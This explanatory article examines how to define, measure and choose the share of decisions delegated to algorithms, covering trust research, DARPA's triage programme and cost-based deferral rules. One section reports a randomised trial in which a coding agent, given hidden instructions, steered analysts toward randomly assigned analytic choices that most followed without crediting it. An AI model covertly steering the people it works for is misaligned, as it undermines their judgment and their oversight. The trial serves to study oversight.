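# How much to delegate to algorithms: setting and judging delegation rates in human-AI decision systems

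## What it means to delegate a decision to an algorithm

Delegating a decision to an algorithm means letting the algorithm's decision take effect without a person reviewing it first. The algorithm may follow fixed rules written by people, or it may be an AI system that learned from past cases. Governments and companies use both kinds to assess claims for social benefits, approve credit, screen job applicants and block suspicious bank transfers. Military researchers are working on algorithms that would decide which casualty to treat first. In many of these systems, the algorithm makes some of the decisions and people make the rest. The delegator is the person who chooses whether to hand a decision over, or which decision-maker to give it to.

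People who build or run such systems often describe the division as a percentage, for instance 60% of decisions to the algorithm in a first phase and 85% in a second. But people delegate decisions for many reasons, some of which have little to do with how well the algorithm decides. A percentage that reflects their preferences is therefore weak evidence of the algorithm's quality until someone has compared it with how well the algorithm performs.

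### Advice, approval and deferral

A doctor who asks a program for a second opinion is taking advice and still makes the decision, however good the program is. With approval, which is closer to delegation, the algorithm prepares a complete decision that takes effect only when a person signs it. The Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), describes a benefits office where software pulls data from an applicant's documents, compares the data with other records and drafts a ruling. An employee then decides and signs.

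In deferral, the algorithm passes a case to a person. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own privacy watchdog, gives the example of a benefits system that settles ordinary claims alone and sends a person those in which the income records contradict what the applicant declared. The EDPS recommends deferral because people too readily assume that systems already work this way. An algorithm can register high uncertainty about a case and still decide it if nobody has built in a rule for deferring. Where a system does defer, the cases the algorithm settles alone are delegated, and the delegator is whoever set the rule.

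People treat letting an algorithm act as a bigger step than asking its opinion. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) gave 121 participants three AI advisors, each matched in some way to the participant's own values, and asked which, if any, they would consult about a new task, allow to draft a message for review, or allow to act on their behalf. Participants rejected all three advisors in 12% of choices about consulting and 38% of choices about acting. The tasks were hypothetical, so these figures record what people expect they would do. An older survey, *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019), described 100 tasks to online workers and offered four degrees of AI involvement. On average, respondents did not favour full automation for any task. AI has changed so much since then that the strength of their reluctance means little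 now, though the 2026 data still show some reluctance to let AI act.

Approving an algorithm's output can amount to delegating the decision. The EDPS argues that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, and its paper borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this. Its example is a risk-assessment tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017. Officers kept the final say on whether to charge a suspect or send them to a rehabilitation programme, but in practice they frequently followed the tool. An older distinction in economics, between formal authority (the right to decide) and real authority (control over what happens), fits this case. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI, arguing that a system that draws up the options can acquire real authority even while managers still have final approval.

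Some researchers also count acceptance as delegation. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) counts a person as delegating when they adopt an answer the AI proposed or leave its output unrevised. Under this section's definition, someone who reads a proposal and accepts it has approved it rather than delegated the decision. A 60% delegation rate in that experiment would therefore measure something different from a 60% rate in a system that acts alone.

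Engineers and soldiers describe the same range of arrangements by where the person stands relative to a "loop" of decision and action. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person has made or approved it. With a human on the loop, the algorithm acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human off the loop (or "out of" it), the algorithm acts without any person taking part. The order of events is slightly different in military use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a US weapon with a human in the loop engages only targets that an operator has already selected, whereas in the Spanish benefits office the algorithm makes a proposal before the person decides. Delegation covers both the on-the-loop and off-the-loop arrangements, since in each the decision takes effect before anyone reviews it. Two systems that delegate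 the same share of decisions can therefore leave people with very different power to stop a series of bad decisions.

### An example with 1,000 cases

Suppose an office has 1,000 cases to decide, each with a right answer that someone can check afterwards. The cases come in two types, and the algorithm does better than the person on type A but worse on type B.

| | Cases | Algorithm right | Person right |
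|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 700 | 95% (665 cases) | 85% (595 cases) |
| Type B | 300 | 60% (180 cases) | 80% (240 cases) |
| All | 1,000 | 84.5% (845 cases) | 83.5% (835 cases) |

The office must decide how many of the 1,000 cases to hand to the algorithm. The bottom row favours the algorithm by ten cases. A manager who saw only that row might hand over every case, or might decide that such a small advantage is not worth the trouble and hand over none.

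The delegation rate is the share of all decisions that the delegator hands to the algorithm, so an office that hands over 600 of its 1,000 cases has a rate of 60%. A delegation preference is the share of choices in which delegators pick one decision-maker over another when shown both. If the office's staff compare the algorithm with a person 200 times and pick the algorithm 170 times, the preference is 85%, even though none of these choices hands over a case.

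Decision quality is how good the whole system's decisions are, those of people and algorithm together, judged by a standard that doesn't depend on who preferred what. In the example, the standard is the number of right answers out of 1,000, which is 845 if the algorithm decides everything and 835 if the person does.

Two kinds of mistake in using an algorithm lower the quality of decisions. Overreliance is following the algorithm where the person would have done better. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, even among the experienced ones. Underreliance is failing to follow the algorithm where it would have done better. It tends to attract less notice because the resulting mistakes are ordinary human errors. Decisions made at a delegation rate of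 60% can still involve many mistakes of both kinds, because the rate doesn't show which decisions were delegated.

### Why anyone sets a rate

The most obvious reason to delegate is workload. Fraud detection and content filtering produce more cases than any staff could read one by one, and datos.gob.es recommends on-the-loop supervision in such settings for this reason. Another reason is speed. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started a programme on algorithms for battlefield triage and similar decisions. Its announcement of the programme, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), cites the many rapid decisions that military missions demand and proposes that algorithms lighten the load. A third reason is that in some places no person may be reachable. The Congressional Research Service notes that autonomous weapons could operate where communications have failed.

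Human review also takes money and attention. Every case that a person reviews takes time from some other case, and a delegation rate is a crude way to budget that time. As an algorithm improves, each review catches fewer errors, and the pressure to stop reviewing grows. datos.gob.es illustrates the dilemma with a model that is right 99% of the time. The remaining 1% may be many errors if the volume is high, or a few errors with unacceptable consequences, and the percentage alone is not enough to tell which.

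A delegation figure can also be a measurement, used as evidence of trust. DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), written for a research call connected to In the Moment, describes a person's willingness to trust an AI as "instantiated through delegation". This idea comes from a theory about people in organisations.

### Trust as willingness to be vulnerable

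*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters to them, and is willing to depend on this even without being able to check on the other or control what they do. In this model, trust depends on the trusting person's general readiness to trust and their view of the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity.

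Trust in this sense is an attitude, and it carries no risk until someone acts on it. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a supervisor who lets an employee handle an important account and faces the consequences if the employee mishandles it. The supervisor hands over the account if their trust exceeds the risk they perceive in the situation, and otherwise keeps it.

Delegation is an appealing behavioural measure of trust because a delegator who lets a decision through unreviewed gives up the chance to catch a mistake, and so is vulnerable to it. A person who checks every proposal risks much less. Mayer and colleagues likewise count monitoring as a lack of risk taking and would score it in reverse.

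However, the 1995 definition of trust may not extend from employees to algorithms, because it applies only to a party that the trusting person sees as acting with volition. Under this definition, a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. Whether an algorithm is more like the employee or the weather is debatable, and DARPA adopts the definition without settling the point.

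Willingness to delegate also differs from the act of delegating. Mayer and colleagues (1995) wanted to measure trust with surveys and risk taking by observing behaviour. In the test that DARPA (2022) outlined when it launched the programme, triage professionals would see responses from algorithms and from a human, without knowing which was which, and say which decision-maker they would delegate to. No patient depends on the answer, so under the 1995 scheme the test measures willingness rather than risk taking. The difference may matter because, as *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) cautions about much of the earlier research on delegation, stated preferences may not match what people do during a live task.

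Trust predicts how much people intend to delegate. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), when a participant's trust on a task was one point above their own average, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about fifteen times higher. The estimate is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval runs from 7 to 31), but even its lower end is a large effect. Yet some participants kept oversight although they trusted the AI highly, and others delegated fully while trusting it little. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) suggests why the first group kept oversight. A worker may believe that an AI agent is highly accurate and still keep the task because it is personally meaningful, the stakes are high, or they want to be its author. People also weigh their trust in the algorithm against their confidence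 in themselves, so someone who trusts it little may still delegate if they trust their own judgement even less.

### Do people avoid algorithms or favour them?

For some years, research on whether people are willing to rely on algorithms seemed contradictory. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) showed that people become especially reluctant to use a forecasting algorithm after seeing it err, even when they have also seen it outperform a human. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found in six experiments that lay people follow advice more closely when they think it comes from an algorithm.

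Later work treats both findings as true under different conditions. The meta-analysis *AI aversion or appreciation?* pooled 442 effect sizes (from 163 studies, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI*). It supports the view that people favour AI when they think it more capable than humans and see no need to tailor the decision to an individual, and favour humans otherwise. Another synthesis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), covers 76,142 participants in consumer research and finds a mild aversion on average, about a fifth of a standard deviation. This aversion varies with context, is changing quickly and often depends partly on how researchers set up the comparison. The 2015 and 2019 results are best read as history, and a system's designer can't use either to predict whether a particular group of delegators will favour AI or humans.

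*Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports two experiments with 5,639 participants in total. Participants chose between donations to real charities: $5 for a mosquito net that would protect one child, or $7 for vitamin supplements for seven children. In the main version, the experimenters paid out one donation in ten. Some participants could instead delegate the choice to another participant, and others to an AI about whose methods and quality they were told nothing. They delegated significantly more often to the AI, although moral decisions were where aversion to algorithms was most expected. The evidence suggests that they did so partly to shift responsibility. Participants also rated the AI's moral ability higher when they had the option of delegating to it, especially when the money was real. If that pattern holds elsewhere, delegators' ratings of an algorithm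 cannot independently confirm their choice to use it, because the wish to hand over the decision may have raised the ratings.

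## Saying what a delegation percentage counts

A delegation percentage is one number divided by another, and people who report one often don't say what either number counts. At least five different fractions are called delegation percentages, and the office with 1,000 cases could report any of them.

Suppose the office lets the algorithm decide 600 cases alone. In the other 400, the algorithm recommends a decision and a member of staff makes it. Staff decisions match the recommendation in 360 of these. In 240 of the 360, staff would have signed whatever the algorithm recommended, and in the other 120 they worked out the same answer themselves. The office also asks its 20 staff whether they would let the algorithm decide cases alone, and 14 say yes. As before, staff pick the algorithm over a person in 170 of 200 comparisons.

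| Quantity | Numerator | Denominator | In the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation rate | Cases the algorithm decides with no prior review | All cases | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |
| Share of people willing | People who say they would hand decisions over | People asked | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Delegation preference | Choices that go to one decision-maker | Choices between the decision-makers shown | 170 of 200 (85%) |
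| Share of recommendations followed | Decisions that match the recommendation | Decisions a person makes after a recommendation | 360 of 400 (90%) |
| Effective share | Decisions whose outcome the algorithm settles | All cases | 840 of 1,000 (84%) |

All five figures are correct. The preference and the effective share are close only by coincidence.

The share of recommendations followed is easy to calculate from the office's records, but it includes the 120 cases in which the recommendation made no difference. The effective share counts only the 600 cases nobody reviewed and the 240 in which staff would have approved any recommendation. It is much harder to measure because it depends on what staff would have done if the algorithm had recommended something else.

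How often people use AI can also differ widely from how much they delegate to it. According to AI Native Landscape, which summarises a report by the AI company Anthropic, developers used AI in roughly 60% of their work but could fully delegate only 0–20% of their tasks. Those figures have probably changed since.

### Asking people whether they would delegate

Surveys of willingness to delegate usually count people, and the result depends on what respondents think they are agreeing to. In *Who lets AI take over?*, Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026) analysed 2023 survey answers from 30,994 adults in 35 countries. Respondents said how far they agreed with four statements about AI in socially important roles. They were most willing to accept AI as a companion, then as a mental-health adviser, then as a teacher for their children, and least willing to accept it as a doctor.

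The wording may explain part of that ranking. The statements about a companion and a mental-health adviser begin "I would use", while those about a teacher and a doctor begin "I would let". Yankouskaya and colleagues treat agreement with any of them as willingness to delegate, but someone who talks through a minor worry with a chatbot isn't handing over a decision. The stakes also rise in roughly the same order, so the effects of wording and role are hard to separate.

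Willingness also differed by nearly 30 percentage points between countries, even after the researchers adjusted for traits such as optimism and trust in online information. The answers are from 2023, before most people had experience of AI that could act for them.

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US participants, all of whom had used AI before, about AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. Each participant judged nine scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life, giving about 2,600 judgements. A percentage from this survey could therefore be a share of people or a share of judgements, and the two can differ a lot if most people would automate a few tasks and hardly anyone would automate the rest.

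Participants were more willing to automate communication and travel than health or professional work. In their written answers, they often wanted the AI to do much of a task while a person kept some oversight or the final say. For example, an agent could plan a whole trip and leave the traveller to decide whether to book it. If the delegation rate counts decisions, someone can strongly prefer automation and still have a rate of zero.

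### The In the Moment experiment

DARPA's In the Moment programme deals with decisions that have no agreed right answer. In its 2022 announcement, DARPA asked for algorithms that could make such decisions with no person in or on the loop, and excluded approaches that would need one. The first phase was planned to last 24 months and cover triage in small military units with few resources. The second was planned to last 18 months and cover mass-casualty events.

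DARPA gave two examples of algorithms it hoped the research would lead to. One was modelled on a group of highly experienced triage professionals and was something that soldiers with little medical training could use in the field. The other was tuned to one person, the senior surgeon in charge of a combat hospital, who would probably be held responsible for its decisions.

Developers normally test an algorithm by comparing its decisions with the right ones. Where experts disagree there is nothing to compare them with, so DARPA proposed to measure resemblance instead. The programme rests on the idea that people will hand difficult decisions to an algorithm that decides in the way they, or people they trust, would decide. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) and the fuller announcement describe how researchers would test this:

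1. A small pool of trusted professionals, perhaps three to five people, answer questions about triage scenarios. Each works alone, and most questions offer a fixed set of options. The scenarios recreate pressures of real triage, such as lack of time.
2. Researchers use the answers to estimate each person's decision-making attributes. Examples are how much risk the person accepts, and whether they look for the best option or take the first that is good enough. The pool's attributes form a distribution, which can be wide because nobody expects its members to agree.
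3. Developers build an aligned algorithm that takes these attributes into account. The baseline algorithm has no knowledge of them.
4. Both algorithms respond to the same scenarios, as does a human triage professional who serves as the experimental control. An algorithm gets a high alignment score, on a scale that notionally runs from 0 to 1, if its attributes fall where those of the trusted people cluster.
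5. Several triage professionals compare the responses blind and say whom they would delegate to.

This is a sensible way to test whether alignment affects people's choices. Because the professionals don't know who made which decisions, a general liking or dislike of AI can't sway them. If the two algorithms are otherwise equally capable, the attributes explain any preference for the aligned one. The human control shows how both algorithms compare with a person.

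The resulting percentage is a delegation preference. It is the share of choices between the aligned algorithm and the baseline in which the professional picks the aligned algorithm. The professional must pick one of the two, and no one asks whether they would rather treat the casualties themselves.

The programme's figures of 60% and 85% refer to a choice between two algorithms, in which people with no preference would pick the aligned one about 50% of the time. A result of 60% is therefore only ten points above indifference, whereas a delegation rate of 60% would mean that an algorithm decides most cases. The result also depends on the baseline algorithm, so the aligned algorithm could score higher next year without improving if DARPA compared it with a worse baseline.

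Blinding also has a drawback. The surgeon in charge of a combat hospital would know that the decision-maker was an algorithm and might refuse to use it for that reason, but a blinded comparison can't measure such refusals.

Kitware, a software company that DARPA funded to build aligned algorithms, describes the measure differently. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), published in January, gives DARPA's aim as raising "the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI" from 60% in the first phase to 85%. Taken literally, this is a delegation rate: of every 100 decisions that people make now, AI would make 85. The experiment DARPA announced cannot produce such a number. Kitware may have meant the phrase as shorthand, but a hospital that planned its staffing around it would make a serious mistake. (The company also reports that the second phase is about cybersecurity rather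 than mass casualties, so the 60% and the 85% concern different kinds of decision.)

DARPA's current programme page is more careful, describing the research question as whether alignment "affects willingness to delegate". But a choice between two algorithms answers only part of that question, as a small example shows.

### Preferring an algorithm and keeping the decision

Suppose 100 delegators compare algorithm X with algorithm Y, and 85 prefer X. Someone then asks them a second question: would they hand the decision to the algorithm they prefer, or make it themselves? Ninety would rather make it themselves. The answers might divide like this:

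| | Would hand it over | Would decide themselves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer X | 9 | 76 | 85 |
| Prefer Y | 1 | 14 | 15 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The delegation preference for X is 85%, and the share of people willing to delegate is 10%. If 100 people have ten cases each and those willing to delegate do so, algorithms decide 100 of the 1,000 cases, and X decides 90 of those. Even if every delegator chose X, it would decide only 100 cases, because the other 90 people keep their own.

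A delegation preference can also understate the delegation rate. If all 100 people were glad to hand over their cases but split evenly between X and Y, the preference would be 50% and the delegation rate 100%. A delegation preference therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the delegation rate.

Researchers who want to know whether people would delegate at all can easily fix this by adding the option "I would decide this myself" and reporting how many choose it. According to its programme page, DARPA plans to assess whether people will delegate to the algorithms in a virtual-reality test environment, and an option to refuse would make that test much more informative.

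### Decisions an algorithm settles without being given them

In the office example, the algorithm determined the outcome of 240 cases that staff had formally decided. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (October 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured this kind of influence. Fifty professional analysts worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advice service for farms, and its board would keep the service only if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%. The analysts had to estimate the gain and recommend what to do.

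On the way they faced four choices, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets them out:

- They could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost.
- They could compare the productivity levels of enrolled and other farms, with statistical adjustments, or compare how productivity changed over time in each group.
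- They could estimate the effect on enrolled farms only or on the cooperative's whole membership.
- They could count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produced more.

According to *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, each of these choices could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to change whether it meets the board's threshold.

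A separate coin flip for each analyst and each choice determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about this, and KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that none guessed.

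The analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In 39% of the decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, so they had no settled view to give up. But when an analyst had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time.

The participants' own accounts gave little sign of this. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, the paper on the trial, that 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments when they explained their choices, some almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

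Formally, the analysts made all of these choices themselves, so the delegation rate was zero. An employer who relied on their written explanations would have found that about one in seven analysts mentioned the agent.

### Why the effective share is 72% and not 86%

The 86% is a share of recommendations followed, so it includes cases where the analyst would have chosen the same option anyway. The coin flip makes it possible to remove those cases. Herdagdelen and colleagues call one option in each pair A and compare how often analysts chose A when the agent favoured it and when the agent favoured the other option. The difference was 72 percentage points.

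To see how the two figures fit together, take 100 decisions. In 72 of them, the analyst goes with the agent whichever option it favours. In the other 28, the analyst has a firm view and the agent makes no difference. But the coin will land on the analyst's own choice in about half of those 28, which adds 14 agreements that the agent did nothing to bring about. Agreement is then 72 + 14 = 86. With two options and a fair coin, the general rule is:

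effective share = 2 × share followed − 100%

and 2 × 86% − 100% = 72%. An analyst who ignored the agent completely would still agree with it half the time, and the rule correctly gives an effective share of zero. It assumes that nobody does the opposite of what the agent suggests just because the agent suggested it. If a few analysts did, the share who followed the agent would be somewhat above 72%.

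The rule works only because the agent's position was random. In the benefits office, the algorithm and the staff look at the same documents, so they will often agree for good reasons, and no formula can turn 90% agreement into an effective share. The office could ask staff to write down their own answer in a sample of cases before they see the recommendation. That would show how often they change their minds, although people may be less willing than usual to change an answer they have just written down.

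One objection is that some analysts may simply have been persuaded by a good argument, which is how advice is supposed to work. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along. The effective share is the same either way, since the coin settled the outcome, but the distinction affects how worrying the result is. The trial compared analysts whose agents leaned in opposite directions. It didn't compare advice from an AI with advice from a human colleague, so a confident colleague might have had much the same effect.

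The fact that analysts followed the agent in this trial doesn't show that it decides well, because a coin flip determined what it recommended and both options were defensible. The trial also doesn't show that following the agent was a mistake. The Chinese outlet IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws of method or coding in 6% of the analyses done with AI and 55% of those done without. This comparison is suggestive at best, because only 11 analysts worked without AI, and they chose to, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

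The size of the effect also depends on which decisions one counts. A coin flip also set the agent's position on the final recommendation, where the effect was only 17 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's positions on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Someone who looked only at the final step might therefore overestimate how much control the analysts had kept.

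The 72% figure may not apply in other settings. The agent had instructions to argue for one side, which ordinary agents don't have. The trial used one task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming. Just under a third had two years' experience or less, although IT之家 reports that neither experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence. Anthropic registered its analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Ordinary agents still have leanings, though. Without instructions, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs, so many teams using the same model could make the same choices and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

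### Questions to ask of a reported percentage

- What is the denominator? If the office leaves out 200 cases that it considers too unusual for the algorithm, its 600 delegated cases become 75% of the total instead of 60%.
- Do all cases count equally? The algorithm might decide 60% of claims but only 20% of the money, if the office gives it the small ones.
- Could the delegator have kept the decision? If not, the figure can't show how many people would delegate.
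- What was the algorithm compared with? A preference over a weak algorithm may disappear when the alternative is a competent person.
- Did the choice have consequences, or was it an answer to a survey or a simulated scenario?
- Which steps count as decisions? If the algorithm chooses the measure or draws up the options, it may settle much of the result before anyone records a decision.
- What would have happened if the algorithm had recommended the opposite? Anyone who reports how often people follow an algorithm needs an answer to this before calling the figure influence.

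## Working out the best share when answers can be checked

An office that can check its decisions afterwards can calculate what share of cases to give the algorithm, based on how often the algorithm and the staff get each kind of case wrong and what mistakes and staff time cost. People sometimes choose the delegation rate first instead. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* lists a 2023 simulation in which researchers set a cut-off beforehand so that an AI would clear about half of all breast scans. Such a simulation can show what would happen if the AI cleared half the scans, but not whether half is the right share.

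### The rule for a single case

The expected loss on a case is the average cost of the mistakes that a decider makes on cases like it. If an algorithm gets 5% of such cases wrong and each mistake costs £100, its expected loss is £5 a case. A person who decides the case also spends time on it, which costs the same whether or not the decision is right. The office should therefore hand a case over when

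expected loss of the algorithm < expected loss of the person + cost of the person's time

The total cost is the sum of the costs of the individual cases, and for each case the office chooses one of the two sides of the inequality. As long as the choice on one case doesn't affect any other, the total is smallest when the office picks the smaller side every time. The best share to delegate is therefore the fraction of cases in which the algorithm's side is smaller.

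Suppose for now that, in the office with 1,000 cases, every mistake is equally serious and staff time is free. On type A the algorithm is wrong 5% of the time and the person 15%, so the office gives those cases to the algorithm. On type B the algorithm is wrong 40% of the time and the person 20%, so the person keeps them.

| Who decides | Delegation rate | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides everything | 0% | 835 |
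| Algorithm decides everything | 100% | 845 |
| Algorithm decides type A, person decides type B | 70% | 905 |

The best share is 70%, and 90.5% of the decisions are right. (A 70% rate made up of other cases would do worse.)

The algorithm gets ten more cases right than the person overall because it gets 70 more right on type A and 60 fewer on type B. A manager who delegates every case because the algorithm is better on average loses those 60 cases unnecessarily. The average can also lead a manager to delegate too little. If the algorithm got only 40% of type B cases right, it would score 785 overall, far below the person's 835, and a manager might reject it. But the best share would still be 70% and the result still 905, because the person would decide every type B case.

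### What a person's time is worth

Now suppose that a right decision is worth 1 and that the staff time for each case a person decides costs some fraction of that. The table shows the value of the right decisions minus the cost of the staff time.

| Cost of time per case | Hand over nothing | Hand over type A (70%) | Hand over everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 835 | 905 | 845 |
| 0.1 | 735 | 875 | 845 |
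| 0.2 | 635 | 845 | 845 |
| 0.3 | 535 | 815 | 845 |

On type B cases, the person makes an average of 0.2 more right decisions per case than the algorithm. Once the person's time per case costs more than that gain is worth, the best share to delegate rises from 70% to 100%. If a right decision is worth £100, the threshold is £20 of staff time per case.

The jump is abrupt because the example has only two types of case. In an office whose cases varied more, the best share would rise gradually. But even in this example, a large error in the share can make little financial difference. At £19 a case the best share is 70%, and an office that delegated everything, 30 percentage points too much, would lose only £300 across all 1,000 cases.

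Keeping a person in the process can improve results but cost more than the improvement is worth. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* modelled the UK's breast screening programme, in which two people read each scan. Replacing one reader with AI saved £31 per woman, and replacing both saved £160. Keeping one human reader gave each woman an extra 0.0001 of a year in full health. At the model's value of £20,000 per healthy year, that gain was worth about £2, while keeping the reader cost £129. Keeping the reader would be worthwhile only if a healthy year were valued at more than £1 million.

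Algorithms also cost money. In *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, AI-supported screening of 1,000 people from age 40 to 74 saved €20,703 in reading time, but the AI licence cost €20,840. The licence covered every scan, including those that people went on to read. A cost like that matters when a hospital decides whether to buy the system, but not when it later decides which scans to hand over.

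Often an office has a limited number of staff but has not put a value on their time. If the staff can decide only 200 cases, they should take 200 of the 300 type B cases, where they add most. The delegation rate is then 80% and the office gets 885 right answers. Each further case they could take would add 0.2 of a right answer, so the shortage has the same effect as valuing staff time at 0.2 of a right answer per case. If they had time for 500 cases, they should still take only 300, even if that left them idle, because they would do worse than the algorithm on type A.

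### When some mistakes cost more

In a benefits office, a wrongful refusal may leave a family unable to pay rent, while the office can often recover a wrongful payment. Suppose that on type A all of the algorithm's mistakes are wrongful refusals, all of the person's are wrongful payments, and a wrongful refusal does four times as much harm as a wrongful payment. The algorithm's expected loss is then 0.05 × 4 = 0.20, and the person's is 0.15. The person should keep type A despite making three times as many mistakes, so if staff time is free, the best share falls from 70% to zero. The same holds whenever a wrongful refusal does more than three times as much harm as a wrongful payment.

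Many algorithms produce a score, such as the probability that a scan shows cancer, and the office must choose the score below which nobody looks. If a reader would find every cancer, leaving a scan unread costs the probability of cancer times the cost of missing one. Reading it costs the reader's time. The scan should therefore go unread when

probability of cancer < cost of reading a scan ÷ cost of missing a cancer

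If missing a cancer is as bad as the cost of 1,000 readings, the threshold is 0.1%. If it is as bad as the cost of 5,000, the threshold drops to 0.02% and far fewer scans go unread.

False alarms complicate this, because they lead to further tests and some biopsies. Human readers raise them too, which is a reason to have them read fewer scans, but an AI that raises too many is a poor replacement. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* estimated that AI alone would miss 85 cancers, compared with 144 for conventional double reading, but would raise 4,097 false alarms, substantially more than the alternatives. It found that radiologists working with AI offered better value. *When Machines Will Take Over?* models a hospital's costs and finds that the choice between sharing the work and automating all of it depends on how the disease's prevalence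 compares with the ratio of follow-up costs to liability costs.

### From rejecting cases to learning to defer

The idea began with machines that read printed characters. In papers of 1957 and 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when such a machine should reject a character and leave it to someone else. It should do so whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds the loss from a rejection divided by the loss from an error. This "reject option" is the delegation rule with the simplifying assumption that every rejection carries the same loss, which ignores the possibility that people also struggle with the characters the machine finds hard.

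Learning to defer removes the simplification. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review, credits Madras and colleagues with taking the person's strengths and weaknesses into account. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, explain how such a system works. Its training data contain the right answer to each case and also the answer that a person gave. From these the system learns to decide cases and to estimate how likely the person is to be right. When a new case arrives, it compares the two estimates and passes the case to the person if the person's is higher. (Hemmer and colleagues call this "AI delegation", although the algorithm is passing work to people.)

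In a test of the method, 196 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories such as airplane, bear and boat. People and AI were about equally good at the task overall. The combination did better than either alone, and it made no difference whether participants knew that an AI had picked their photographs. The method needs records of what people decided in cases where the right answer is known, so an office that records only its final decisions can't use it.

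Raghu and colleagues connected this work to the delegation rate in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019). They argued that how much to automate is a different question from whether an algorithm predicts better than a person. Deciding how much to automate means choosing which cases the algorithm should get, and doing this well requires estimates of both human and algorithmic error for each case. Even simple ways of choosing cases improved results on medical tasks that AI researchers had already studied heavily.

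### Cases that look the same

All of this assumes the delegator can tell one type of case from another. If the office couldn't distinguish type A from type B, all 1,000 cases would look the same, with the algorithm wrong in 15.5% of them and the person in 16.5%. Following the rule, the office would then give every case to the algorithm and get 845 right answers. Recognising type B adds 60 right answers without any improvement in the algorithm or the staff.

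In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) study decisions where the person and the machine each see only part of a case. For instance, a shopper knows their own tastes, while a shopping agent knows the market. The best action is a number, such as the highest price worth paying, and the loss is the squared difference between the action taken and the best one. Their example has 16 equally likely situations arranged in a grid. The person sees only the row, and the machine sees only the column.

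| Best action | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Row 4 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The person does best by choosing the row's average. In row 3, this average is always exactly right. In each of the other rows, the average is 12 and the expected loss is 272.

A designer who wants the most accurate machine will have it choose the average of each column: 14, 12, 40 and 10. The machine does better than the person in rows 1, 2 and 4, so the person delegates those and keeps row 3. The machine then never handles a situation from row 3, so the 40s in that row distort its choices with no benefit. If the designer leaves row 3 out, the averages become 5.33, 2.67, 40 and 0.

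| Machine | Its loss if it decides everything | Delegation rate | Loss of person and machine together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate alone | 202 | 75% | 54.5 |
| Built for rows 1, 2 and 4 | 268 | 75% | 5.3 |

The second machine is worse alone but ten times better as a partner. The delegation rate is the same with both, so someone who monitored only the rate would see no difference between them. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) found a similar result with image recognition and simulated human decisions, where specialist models that were individually less accurate than a standard AI made a better team.

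Greenwood and colleagues prove that no efficient method finds the best machine for every problem, assuming that P ≠ NP, as nearly all computer scientists do. One shortcut is to release a machine, see which cases people hand over, retrain it on those cases and repeat. This process always converges, sometimes on a machine that isn't the best available, though in their simulations the result was often close to the best.

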